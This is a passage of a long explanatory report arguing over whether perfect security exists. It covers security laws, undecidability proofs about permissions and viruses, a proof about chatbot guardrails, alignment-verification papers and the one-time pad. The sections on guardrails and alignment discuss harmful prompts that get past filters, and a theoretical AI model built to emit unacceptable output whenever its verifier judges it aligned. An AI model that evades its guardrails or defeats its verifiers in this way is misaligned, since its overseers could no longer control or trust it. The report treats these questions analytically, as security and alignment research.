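# Why perfect security is impossible: the argument that every security mechanism eventually fails

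## What does "no security is perfect" mean, and who says it?

The "Fundamental Theorem of Security" is the claim that "every security system will eventually fail" and that "there is no such thing as a 100% secure system". Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) proposed it under that name in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. Their reply to apparent counterexamples is "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. His co-author, listed as M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.

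A security mechanism, in the broad sense used here, is anything people use to stop an adversary from doing what a rule forbids, such as a door lock, a cipher, a password check or a chatbot filter. People who build these mechanisms have said for decades that none is perfect. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker went further than most. They had a particular reason to care, because they think one failure of a safety mechanism on a superintelligent AI might leave nobody able to try again.

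They assert the theorem without proving it, and they give no premises and no definition of "fail". They support it with examples of failures. Forgers have faked signatures, prisoners have escaped from supermax prisons, thieves have picked locks and emptied bank vaults, and hackers have guessed passwords and fooled biometric scanners. In thousands of years of attempts, they write, "not a single example exists" of a protection that has not eventually failed. But these examples only show that each of these kinds of protection can fail. That somebody has picked a lock doesn't mean every lock has failed or will. Also, a protection that worked until its owner threw it away leaves no story for anyone to put on such a list.

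Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also end with a milder claim than their theorem, concluding that designers will at best arrive at a "probabilistically safe system". A system with a small chance of failing may well never fail while it is in use. Their use of "fail" also covers both trivial and serious failures. From a timeline of AI mishaps they generalise that an AI designed to do some task will eventually fail to do it, and one prediction they draw is that joke-writing software will occasionally not be funny. Over enough jokes that is close to certain, but it is harmless, whereas a bank vault that opens even once for the wrong person could cause a serious loss.

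### Four claims behind one slogan

Someone who says that no security is perfect may mean any of the following.

- Uncertainty: nobody can establish for certain that a mechanism is secure.
- Possible failure: for every mechanism there is some circumstance in which it fails.
- Eventual failure: for every mechanism, the probability of failure approaches one as time passes.
- Planning for failure: designers should build and budget as if the mechanism will fail.

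A house lock shows how these claims differ. Suppose a locksmith has, by luck, made a lock that can't be picked, and its owner cares only about picking. She still can't know that it's unpickable, because she would see the same hundred failed attempts if nobody had yet found the way to pick it (as was the case with two celebrated English locks until 1851). For her lock, uncertainty is true and possible failure is false.

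A security mechanism that could fail may never do so. Suppose a lock that a skilled burglar can open in ten minutes sits on a door in a quiet village for forty years. No skilled burglar comes, and the owner sells the lock for scrap. It could have failed at any time while it was on the door, and the chance that someone would open it over those forty years was perhaps one in twenty. That chance stopped growing when the owner removed the lock, so waiting longer would not make failure more likely.

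Finally, imagine a garden shed in a bad neighbourhood that holds only a rake and some flowerpots. Somebody is bound to force the lock sooner or later, but an alarm and an insurance policy would cost more than the rake, so the owner is right not to plan for the burglary. Whether to plan for a lock's eventual failure depends on what the owner stands to lose, and a claim about how long locks last doesn't include that.

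The first three claims are logically ordered. If a mechanism will eventually fail, then it can fail, and if it can fail, nobody can correctly prove that it can't. The reverse implications don't hold, so no amount of evidence that a mechanism's security is uncertain, or that it can fail, shows that it eventually will. Planning for failure is separate because it is advice. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that most of their houses will never have, and a reader can likewise accept the advice in full while thinking that the theorem is false.

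### Secure against whom, for how long, at what cost

A security policy states who may do what. In the house example, the policy is that only the family may come in, and the lock is the mechanism that enforces it. An attacker is someone with a motive and the means to break the policy. *Schneider on Security*, a text by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, describes vulnerabilities as "unintended aspects of a system's design, implementation, or configuration" that attackers exploit. A lock that a bent wire can open has a design flaw, a bolt that the carpenter fitted too short for the frame has an implementation flaw, and leaving a key under the doormat is a configuration flaw.

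A breach occurs when an attacker actually breaks the policy. A lock can have a vulnerability for its whole life without a breach, and a breach can also happen when the lock works as its maker intended, as when a burglar climbs in through the kitchen window. In that case the security of the house has failed but the lock hasn't, and the 2016 theorem doesn't specify which of them it means by "security system".

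A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about who attacks, with what means and through which routes. Schneider advises designers to settle this before planning defences, because otherwise they risk building "a system that defends against the wrong adversary".

The word "secure" has no definite meaning without a threat model. In *Answering the Wrong Questions Is No Answer*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (2009) called it "a nonsensical question" to ask how to make a system secure against all threats, since a computer that controls a satellite faces different threats from one in an elementary school. He noted that an attacker who doesn't mind attracting notice can reliably put any system out of service with enough nuclear weapons. A school's password policy isn't expected to prevent that. Spafford also cited a law from Robert Courtney, one of the first computer security professionals,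 that nothing useful can be said about a mechanism's security outside a specific application and environment.

A security specification should also state how long the protection must last. A lock that resists attack for ten minutes is secure on a street patrolled every five minutes, but inadequate on a remote farm. A cipher for tomorrow's troop movements needs to last until tomorrow, while one for medical records may need to last a lifetime.

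Cost matters to both attackers and defenders. Spafford thought security was usually sufficient if an attack would cost far more than the attacker expected to gain. Kicksecure's *Reasonable Security*, a page from the makers of a hardened operating system, quotes a rule that the computer scientist Butler Lampson gave in 2000, which is to balance the cost of protection against the risk of loss. He defined that risk as the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by its probability. If a burglary would cost $4,000 to recover from and has a 2% chance of happening each year, the risk is $80 a year. A better lock that halves the chance reduces the risk by $40 a year, so it is worth buying at $30 a year but not at $60, even though the house is easier to rob without it.

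Stating all this gives "secure" a meaning, but doesn't make it certain that a system is secure. System Overlord's *security is not an absolute* (2018), written by a practitioner tired of being asked "Is this secure?", says that the question is often impossible to answer with certainty, even for a particular threat model.

The claim that "every security system will eventually fail" is close to trivial if the attacker has unlimited means and time, because such an attacker can always use nuclear weapons. It is a substantial prediction if it covers only the attackers a mechanism's designers had in mind and the period for which its owners need it. A list of past failures does little to support that prediction unless each entry also records who attacked and what the defence was supposed to withstand.

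### What practitioners have claimed

The best-known statement comes from Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of the RSA cipher. He first presented his laws of security in a keynote in the 1980s, when, according to Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’*, some people were still optimistic that computers and networks could be made secure. He presented them again in June 2003 in his lecture for the Turing Award, the premier prize in computing. Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) preserves the slide. The first law is "Absolutely secure systems do not exist", the second is "To halve your vulnerability, you have to double your expenditure", and the third is that cryptography "is typically bypassed, not penetrated".

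The first law means that any system can fail. At the RSA Conference in 2015, Shamir repeated it and extended it to the future, saying that fully secure systems do not exist and won't exist later. Even this doesn't mean that every system will eventually fail, since a system can be less than fully secure throughout its life and never be breached.

His second law has a simple mathematical form. If each halving of vulnerability doubles the bill, then vulnerability multiplied by expenditure stays constant:

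V = V₀C₀ / C

where V₀ is the vulnerability at the starting budget C₀, and C is the new budget. Ten halvings bring vulnerability down to about a thousandth of where it started and cost 1,024 times as much. V never reaches zero for any finite C. Shamir's slide has no unit for vulnerability and no data, so this is a rule of thumb, but it does explain why he thought perfection a poor target. In 2015 he put the same thought less formally: anyone trying to find the last bug, or to stop the most sophisticated attacker, has to spend "totally unreasonable money". Time appears nowhere in the formula. It describes how much weakness remains at a given budget, and is silent on whether anyone will exploit it.

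The third law may even count against the claim that every individual mechanism eventually fails. Kabay (2004), in *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*, reports Shamir as saying that he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in by heavy-duty cryptanalysis, the mathematical breaking of ciphers, because they used easier routes. In the same lecture, Shamir predicted that AES, then the new American encryption standard, would remain secure for the foreseeable future. This is consistent with his statement that absolutely secure systems do not exist, because a system can fail even if one of its mechanisms holds. According to Kabay, Shamir concluded from the laws that systems should be secure enough. Postage stamps are a ridiculous security measure but work for millions of people, as do newspaper machines that let a customer who has paid for one copy take the whole pile.

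Spafford's most famous line is a joke, which Farrow (2014), in *Musings*, dates to 1989: the only truly secure system is switched off, set in concrete and locked in a lead-lined room with armed guards, "and even then I have my doubts". Those doubts, if taken seriously, are a form of the uncertainty claim. In a more careful version from 2009, Spafford wrote that no real system has perfect security, because hardware fails, people make mistakes and attacks come from unexpected directions. He added that "every system can be defeated in some manner" by an attacker with enough motivation and resources, including time. This is again a claim that failure is possible, but with a condition. Spafford means the time an attacker spends working, whereas Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's "just wait longer" refers to calendar time, which passes even when nobody is attacking. His practical advice was to build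 defences against the likely threats until the risk is acceptable, which is different from assuming that every defence will fall.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, has made the uncertainty claim. *Cyber Security*, a NIST factsheet archived in 2008, states that there is "no known way to measure the absolute security of a given system". People also attribute to NIST a remark that ties absolute security to unlimited cost, citing Gilbert (1994), *A Study of Federal Agency Needs for Information Technology Security*. However, Dennis Gilbert was reporting what federal staff wanted, based on interviews with about 85 people and 224 survey responses, and he warned that NIST did not necessarily share the opinions he had collected. He himself observed that some people look for a "silver bullet" and that there is none, while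 his interviewees kept asking how much protection was good enough. As a point about money, the remark about unlimited cost fits Shamir's second law and supports the claim that security can fail for anyone with a finite budget, but it doesn't show whether that failure will ever happen.

Eric Diehl, a security engineer, comes closest to the 2016 theorem. His first law is that attackers will always find a way, and he says, without conditions, that any secure system is doomed to fail. Yet he also calls this a heuristic, and he wants designers to put it at the heart of their work instead of denying it, which means planning for failure. Designers can follow the heuristic, and probably should where the stakes are high, without believing that it is true of every lock and cipher they use.

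## Do theorems of logic rule out perfect security?

Shamir's and Diehl's laws are rules of thumb, but other writers claim that mathematics rules out perfect security. They rely on theorems about undecidable questions, which no single procedure can answer correctly for every case. The classic theorems are sound, but they rule out less than people often suppose, and a recent attempt to extend them to AI chatbots has a gap in its last step.

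### Can a permission leak?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a designer can tell in advance who might end up with access to what. They described a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), each column is an object such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one of their examples Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

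| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a short list of operations that can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. For instance, the command that gives Joe read access first checks that Sam owns the file.

A right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that didn't already hold it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Leaks aren't always bad, since users may share their own files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the trusted users from the matrix before asking whether a right can leak.

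They proved that no procedure can answer that question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. The proof shows that a permission system can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of internal states. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever finish.

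- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state is another right, which only the subject under the head has over itself.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for the right symbol and state, replaces them and moves the state to a neighbouring subject. If the head runs past the last cell, a command creates a new subject.

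The right that stands for the machine's final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. Anyone who could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues also found a fixed set of commands for which no procedure can classify every starting matrix as safe or unsafe.

The same paper also shows that a procedure can decide safety if every command performs only one operation. Any possible leak can then happen within a limited number of steps, so the procedure can try every sequence up to that length. The paper describes such systems as "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the proof. It ignored commands that delete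 rights, but deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. They repaired the proof and showed that the general question remains undecidable under several other meanings of "safe".

More useful systems can be decidable too. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year a system whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size.

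The general result also depends on commands that create new subjects or objects without limit. Without them there are only finitely many possible matrices, so a search must end, although it may take far too long. With five rights, ten subjects and twenty objects, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible matrices, or about 10³⁰¹. Harrison and colleagues proved that this restricted question is among the hardest that can be answered using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and thought it probably needs exponential time. Real computers can hold only a limited number of objects, so for them the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

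### Can a program detect every virus?

Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of computer viruses, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. In Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, he asked whether a detector could examine any program and always tell correctly whether it is a virus. Suppose such a detector exists and call it D. Then somebody can write the following program, which contains D and runs it on the program's own code:

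```
program CV:
    if D(CV) returns "virus":
        do nothing
    otherwise:
        copy CV into another program
```

If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program, so D is wrong again. Therefore, no detector can be right about every program. Turing's proof about halting works the same way, using a program that runs forever if a supposed halting detector returns "halts".

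CV is an odd program that nobody would need to write. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a proof that doesn't require the suspect program to contain the detector. For any program P, one can build a new program that first runs P and then infects a file. While P runs, the new program diverts everything P writes to a temporary copy of the files, so P can't infect anything itself. The new program is a virus if P finishes and harmless if P runs forever. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem.

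Cohen wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some particular scheme, and any particular scheme can be evaded by some particular virus. His example was a detector that looks for the number 1234567 on a program's first line, which an attacker can defeat by changing the number. The second claim goes beyond his theorem, which shows only that every detector makes mistakes. Those mistakes can be false alarms. If D returns "virus" for CV, D is wrong, but CV infects nothing. A detector that flags every program would make the computer useless, but it would never miss a virus.

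### The general theorem

Henry Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this kind of result to almost any question about what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states it in terms of partial computable functions, which are the functions computed by programs that may run forever on some inputs. If a set contains some but not all of these functions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes is in the set.

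The set P might contain all functions that never output a customer's password. Some programs have this property and some don't, so no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof resembles Evans's. Suppose that programs that never output anything lack the property, and let G be a program that has it. (If silent programs have the property, as they do in the password example, we can run the argument with the opposite property.) For any program Q, we can build a program that runs Q and then does whatever G does. This new program has the property only if Q finishes, so an algorithm that could decide the property would also solve the halting problem.

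Rice's theorem applies to what a program does, not to how it is written. For example, it doesn't cover whether a program has more than a hundred lines, which is easy to decide. Cohen's result is close to a special case of the theorem if changes to files count as output. The access-matrix result has a similar proof but isn't strictly a case of Rice's theorem, because permission systems aren't programs and researchers first had to show that such systems can simulate programs.

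### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that for every checker there is some program it gets wrong, but there is no program that every checker gets wrong. For any program, either a checker that always returns "secure" or one that always returns "insecure" will be right. This doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which, but it does mean that undecidability is a property of whole classes of programs and never of a single program.

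People can often prove what they need to know about a single program. For example, anyone can read a program that prints "hello" and stops, and confirm that it doesn't output anybody's password. Harrison and colleagues compared their result to one about the grammars of programming languages. No procedure can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but someone can still write a grammar for a particular language and prove that it is unambiguous. They added that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people trying to verify operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases.

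Proofs have limits too. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 applies to any consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. Every such system has statements that it can neither prove nor refute. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, some of these statements concern the safety of programs, so a program can be safe even though nobody can prove it from the chosen axioms. This supports the claim that security is uncertain, at least for some programs. But engineers choose which programs to write, and they can avoid those whose safety they can't prove.

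They can also build a checker that rejects whatever it can't verify. The grammar example includes such a checker, a test called LR(k). Every grammar that passes is unambiguous, while a grammar that fails may or may not be. Since most programming languages have grammars that pass, the test's refusals cost little. A computer that runs only programs with a checked proof of harmlessness would refuse many harmless programs, including CV, but the theorems allow it to refuse every harmful one. (Whether the proof matches the real machine is another matter, and security proofs have failed for that reason.)

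Cohen, who proved the best-known impossibility result about viruses, also described ways to stop them completely without a checker. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), he noted that a virus can't spread between users who share nothing, and that it can't infect a system where nobody can alter any program and no information can affect what programs do. He concluded that isolationism was the only provably "safe" policy at the time, but that it was unacceptable to people who wanted to benefit from each other's work.

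Evans adds that the theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory, which nobody can build. A machine with finite memory has finitely many configurations. If it runs for more steps than it has configurations, it must have repeated one, and a deterministic machine that repeats a configuration will loop forever. Running any real computer for long enough could therefore solve the halting problem for it. However, a device with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with about 2,467 digits, so nobody could finish the test.

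Undecidability is therefore relevant mainly to uncertainty, one of the four claims behind "no security is perfect". It doesn't establish that every mechanism can fail, since an access matrix from which no right can leak is safe even if no general procedure can show that it is. Undecidability has even less to do with eventual failure, because the theorems don't cover attackers or how long a failure would take.

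### A proof about chatbot guardrails

A more recent theorem seems to go further. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that no set of guardrails can protect a chatbot against every harmful prompt. Guardrails are the filters, rules and monitors that stop a chatbot from responding to requests its operator forbids. Vassilev posted the paper as a preprint in December 2025, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026. NIST's June 2026 announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, quotes him as saying that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

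Vassilev's proof adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Chaitin's version concerns the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one string, so all but finitely many strings need a program longer than n bits.

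Proving this about a particular string is much harder. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string needs a program of more than a million bits, and then prints that string. Suppose also that the search program is 50,000 bits long, including 20 bits that store the number one million. If it printed a string, a 50,000-bit program would have printed something that needs a program of more than a million bits. So if the axioms prove only true statements, the search never succeeds, even though infinitely many strings need programs that long.

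Vassilev applies this to prompts in five steps.

1. An organisation has a policy Π. Let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". This set is infinite, because adding harmless text to the longest blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block.
2. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 if T is true and p is a proof of it that C can verify. Vassilev treats guardrails as checkers.
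3. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, let T be the statement that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many of its prompts.
4. Write a program that goes through every prompt in Γ and every possible proof, in order of length, until C returns 1 for some x, and then outputs x. The number n appears in it only once and takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits.
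5. If C could verify every true statement of this kind, the program would find a suitable x and output it. But then a program shorter than n bits would have output a prompt that needs more than n bits, which is a contradiction.

Therefore there is a true statement T that C can't verify with any proof. The argument up to this point is standard, and it works as long as a program can list the prompts in Γ. Vassilev then concludes that there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy.

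### Does a harmful prompt get through?

The objections below are this report's own analysis. A limited search found restatements of the result, such as CADE's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails*, but no published critique of the proof.

The truth that the checker can't establish in the proof is about how long a program has to be to print a prompt x, not whether x is harmful or whether a filter stops it. A filter doesn't need to know that length. Every x in the proof comes from Γ, the set of prompts that the policy already blocks.

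A chatbot's only policy might be to block any prompt that contains the letter q. Infinitely many prompts contain a q, so Vassilev's theorem applies, and for large enough n the checker can't verify, for any such prompt, that it needs a program of more than n bits. But a filter that scans each prompt once for a q will block every forbidden prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that some forbidden prompt gets through.

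A filter that blocks everything is a simpler counterexample. It is a finite guardrail, and no harmful prompt gets past it. The filter is useless, but Vassilev's proof doesn't assume that a chatbot must be useful, so it can't rule the filter out. Any theorem with his conclusion would need that assumption, as well as one that connects harmfulness to something a filter can't determine.

Vassilev could reply that harmful intent isn't like the letter q. His paper also argues that human language is ambiguous without limit, so people can hide a harmful request in endless ways. That is plausible, and it may well be why real guardrails fail so often. However, his proof doesn't assume this ambiguity, so the theorem doesn't support his claim that a harmful prompt will get through. That claim rests on the ambiguity of language and the record of attacks.

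A weaker theorem applies to some chatbots. Suppose users can submit a program of any length for an assistant to run, and the policy forbids programs that would ever delete a file. By the same argument as for viruses, no filter can block every forbidden program and allow every permitted one. An operator who cares enough about the files can accept blocking some permitted programs and have the filter refuse any program it can't verify.

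Real chatbots accept prompts only up to a certain length, called the context window, and Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for them. Because the number of prompts is now finite, programs of up to n bits may be able to output every forbidden prompt. If they can't, he repeats the search argument. If they can, the statement T is false for every forbidden prompt, and he counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never verifies T. But this doesn't satisfy the theorem, which requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

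The second case also has a gap. The contradiction arises only if n is larger than the length of the whole search program, which includes the checker. But n can't grow indefinitely here, because every prompt that fits in the window has a program not much longer than itself that prints it. If the checker contained a table of the answers for every possible prompt, the search program would be far longer than any prompt, and there would be no contradiction.

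Such a table could also do the filtering directly, with one entry per prompt that records whether to block it. A finite filter with no errors is therefore possible in principle for any policy that gives a definite answer for each prompt. But nobody could build the table, because even for prompts of exactly 100 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, it would need 27¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴³. Vassilev observes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every string that fits in a real context window. He also stresses that a policy has far fewer rules than there are prompts, but a single rule can cover an enormous number of prompts, as the letter q shows. The size of the table is a good reason to expect gaps in real filters, but this obstacle is practical rather than logical.

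A proof that some harmful prompt exists would establish only that a system can fail, because someone still has to find the prompt. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding it. The NIST release nevertheless advises organisations to prepare for "when, not if," an exploit occurs. That may be sensible advice, but such a proof would not show that an exploit will eventually occur.

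### Is the alignment of AI undecidable?

Here, an AI system is aligned if it does what its designers intend. Several authors have applied Rice's theorem to alignment. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) credits Alfonseca and colleagues with earlier proofs that no procedure can decide for every AI system whether it would harm humans, or whether people could contain it. These proofs use the halting problem, much as Evans's proof about viruses does. They don't show that containment must fail, because an isolated computer restricts every program on it, and its operator needn't predict what each would do.

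Melo and colleagues assume there is a judge, a function J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. They use Rice's theorem to show that no verifier can decide, for every AI model, whether the judge would approve the model's output for every input. For any proposed verifier, they describe a model that contains the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and produces an unacceptable output for some input if the verifier returns "aligned". This is the same construction as Cohen's CV, with misaligned outputs in place of infection.

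Their paper also contains the reply that the theorem concerns arbitrary models, which nobody has to use. Designers can start from parts they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, which gives an infinite supply of provably aligned systems. This depends on finding combinations that preserve the property. Stopping is easy to preserve, because two steps that each finish will also finish when run one after the other. Other properties are harder to preserve. A program that reads a secret file but sends nothing is harmless, as is one that sends messages but reads no secrets, yet together they can leak the secret.

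Melo and colleagues also propose filtering the outputs. The system runs the model, passes the result to the judge, and replaces anything the judge rejects with a default output that the judge accepts. Every final output is then acceptable to the judge, whatever the model produces, provided that the model and the judge always finish running. For example, if a model is supposed to report a probability, a final step that forces its answer to lie between 0 and 1 guarantees a valid number, even if the model's estimates are inaccurate.

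For a model that always finishes and takes inputs of L bits, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs instead. For 64 bits that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tests, and chatbots accept far longer inputs. Melo and colleagues note that a language model that produces one reply in a fixed number of steps always finishes, but an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly, may not. They suggest adding a counter that forces the whole system to stop.

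The weak point, as they acknowledge, is the judge, the function that decides whether an output is acceptable. A function that recognises a number between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but nobody has written one that recognises every answer that would help someone build a weapon, or every series of individually harmless answers that would do so together. The guarantee of alignment is real but only as good as the definition of acceptable output, which is hard to write for reasons other than Rice's theorem.

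Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite systems that always stop does not solve the problem. He uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. Treating possible hardware configurations as finite structures, he concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. He concedes that an algorithm can decide the safety of any single fixed finite system, though this may be intractably slow. But a company releasing one system on known hardware needs a certificate only for that system, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out.

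His more interesting argument concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the rule that turns each version into the next preserves the system's safety status. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of staying safe. He infers that a system can receive lasting certification only if it has stopped changing what it computes.

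That inference holds only if Φ turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, which his theorem assumes. Designers can try to choose an update rule that never does this. For example, a chess program could replace its strategy every night but pass each chosen move through a fixed check that substitutes a legal move for an illegal one. It could keep changing for as long as there were new strategies to try, and it would never make an illegal move. More generally, a system could adopt only those changes that come with a checked proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita treats such methods as sacrificing generality, which is fair, since the system would have to reject some safe improvements. How much it would lose is unknown, and his theorem provides no estimate.

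Arguments from computational difficulty avoid the objection that real machines are finite. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying the safety of a sufficiently flexible AI system is coNP-complete, even if some error is tolerable. For a problem of this kind, anyone who has an unsafe input can quickly show that the system is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no unsafe input exists. A system that reads just 300 yes-or-no facts has about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, so testing them all is impossible in practice.

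This is a more realistic obstacle than undecidability, but it concerns the worst case, and designers can aim for systems that are easier to check. Yao also calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible, arguing that training would need examples covering rules that nobody can fully list. At most, that argument would show that training alone can't guarantee safety, and it doesn't apply to a filter or restriction added afterwards. One option Yao leaves open is to limit the capability of AI systems so that people can still verify them.

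## Why are systems with security proofs still broken?

A security proof shows that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Undecidability doesn't rule out proofs about individual systems, and people have written them for ciphers, compilers and the core of an operating system. Attackers have still broken some of these systems, usually by exploiting a false assumption or something the model left out rather than a mistake in the mathematics.

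### A cipher that waiting doesn't weaken

The one-time pad is the best candidate for a perfect security mechanism. The sender and receiver share a secret key, a string of random digits as long as the message. The sender combines each digit of the message with the next digit of the key, the receiver reverses the step, and both then destroy that part of the key. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that someone who intercepts the encrypted message learns nothing about its content.

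Lecture notes from Boston University give a modern definition of this property, which is called perfect secrecy. For every message m and every ciphertext c (the encrypted text),

Pr[message = m | ciphertext = c] = Pr[message = m]

The left side is the probability that the message is m after an eavesdropper has seen c, and the right side is the probability before that.

Suppose a general wants to send a one-bit message, 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait", and the enemy already thinks an attack is 70% likely. The key is also one bit, chosen by tossing a fair coin. The ciphertext is 0 if the message and key are the same and 1 if they differ. The enemy intercepts a 1. Either the message is 1 and the key is 0, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or the message is 0 and the key is 1, which has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The chance of an attack is therefore 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7, the same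 as before. If the coin were biased and gave key 0 nine times out of ten, the chance would be 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%, and the enemy would have learned a lot from the ciphertext.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. An enemy can try every key on an intercepted ciphertext, and each key gives one candidate message. If there were fewer keys than messages, some messages would be missing from the list and the enemy could rule them out. Sending a gigabyte of arbitrary data with perfect secrecy therefore requires a gigabyte of key, delivered secretly in advance. This is why most people use ciphers with short keys, whose security depends on unproven assumptions about how hard certain calculations are.

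Shannon's proof that the one-time pad is secure holds however much computing power or time the attacker has. Someone who tries every key will find every possible message of the right length, with no way to tell which one is real. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's reply to apparent counterexamples, "just wait longer", therefore doesn't apply to a message whose key is random, secret, used once and then destroyed. The one-time pad is an exception to the claim that every mechanism can fail, if "fail" means that an eavesdropper learns something from the ciphertext.

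The proof doesn't cover other kinds of failure. An enemy who can alter the general's message in transit but can't read it could still flip the bit and turn an order to attack into an order to wait. A spy could also photograph the pad.

### How reused keys exposed Soviet messages

Soviet diplomats and spies used one-time pads in the 1940s. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a documentary history published by the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), includes an account by Cecil Phillips, one of the American codebreakers. A clerk used a codebook to turn words and phrases into four-digit numbers, then added digits from the pad. For a few months in early 1942, when the Soviet regime was under great strain from the war, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of key and bound them into different pads. Clerks in different offices could then use the same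 key without knowing it.

Suppose one clerk encrypts the code number 4712 and another encrypts 4160, both with the key 9385. They add each pair of digits without carrying, so the ciphertexts are 3097 and 3445. An analyst who subtracts the second from the first, without borrowing, gets 0652. Subtracting 4160 from 4712 in the same way also gives 0652, because the key cancels out. If the analyst correctly guesses one code number, they can use this difference to calculate the other.

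Lieutenant Richard Hallock found evidence of the duplicate pages in autumn 1943 by studying Soviet trade messages. A year later his colleagues found that some KGB messages used the same pad pages as trade messages. The KGB had unintentionally helped them in May 1944 by changing how it marked each telegram's starting point on the pad. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, who was reconstructing a KGB codebook he had never seen, read a message listing leading scientists on the American atomic bomb project. The decrypted messages later helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from the project to the Soviet Union.

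According to NSA's *Venona Story*, analysts deciphered at least part of 49% of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, 15% of those from 1943, and only 1.8% of those from 1942, which contained very few duplicated pages. When the project ended in 1980, after 37 years, passages that the duplication hadn't affected were still unreadable, and NSA describes them as "unrecoverable". Shannon's theorem therefore held wherever the Soviets met its conditions. The system failed because a printing centre had broken one of those conditions, and the clerks had no easy way to notice.

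### What the seL4 proofs covered

Unlike a one-time pad, an operating system is too complex to describe in a paragraph. The best-known attempt to prove one secure is seL4, a microkernel that researchers in Australia developed. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.

The researchers proved that seL4's code does what its specification describes, and the seL4 project adds "and nothing more". They also proved that programs can't change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without permission. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* presents the confidentiality result as the first fully machine-checked proof of its kind for a general-purpose microkernel. It applies to the actual 8,830 lines of C code, whereas earlier proofs about information flow had used simplified, handwritten models. Böhme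 (2024) reports in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that the proof took about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for every line of code.

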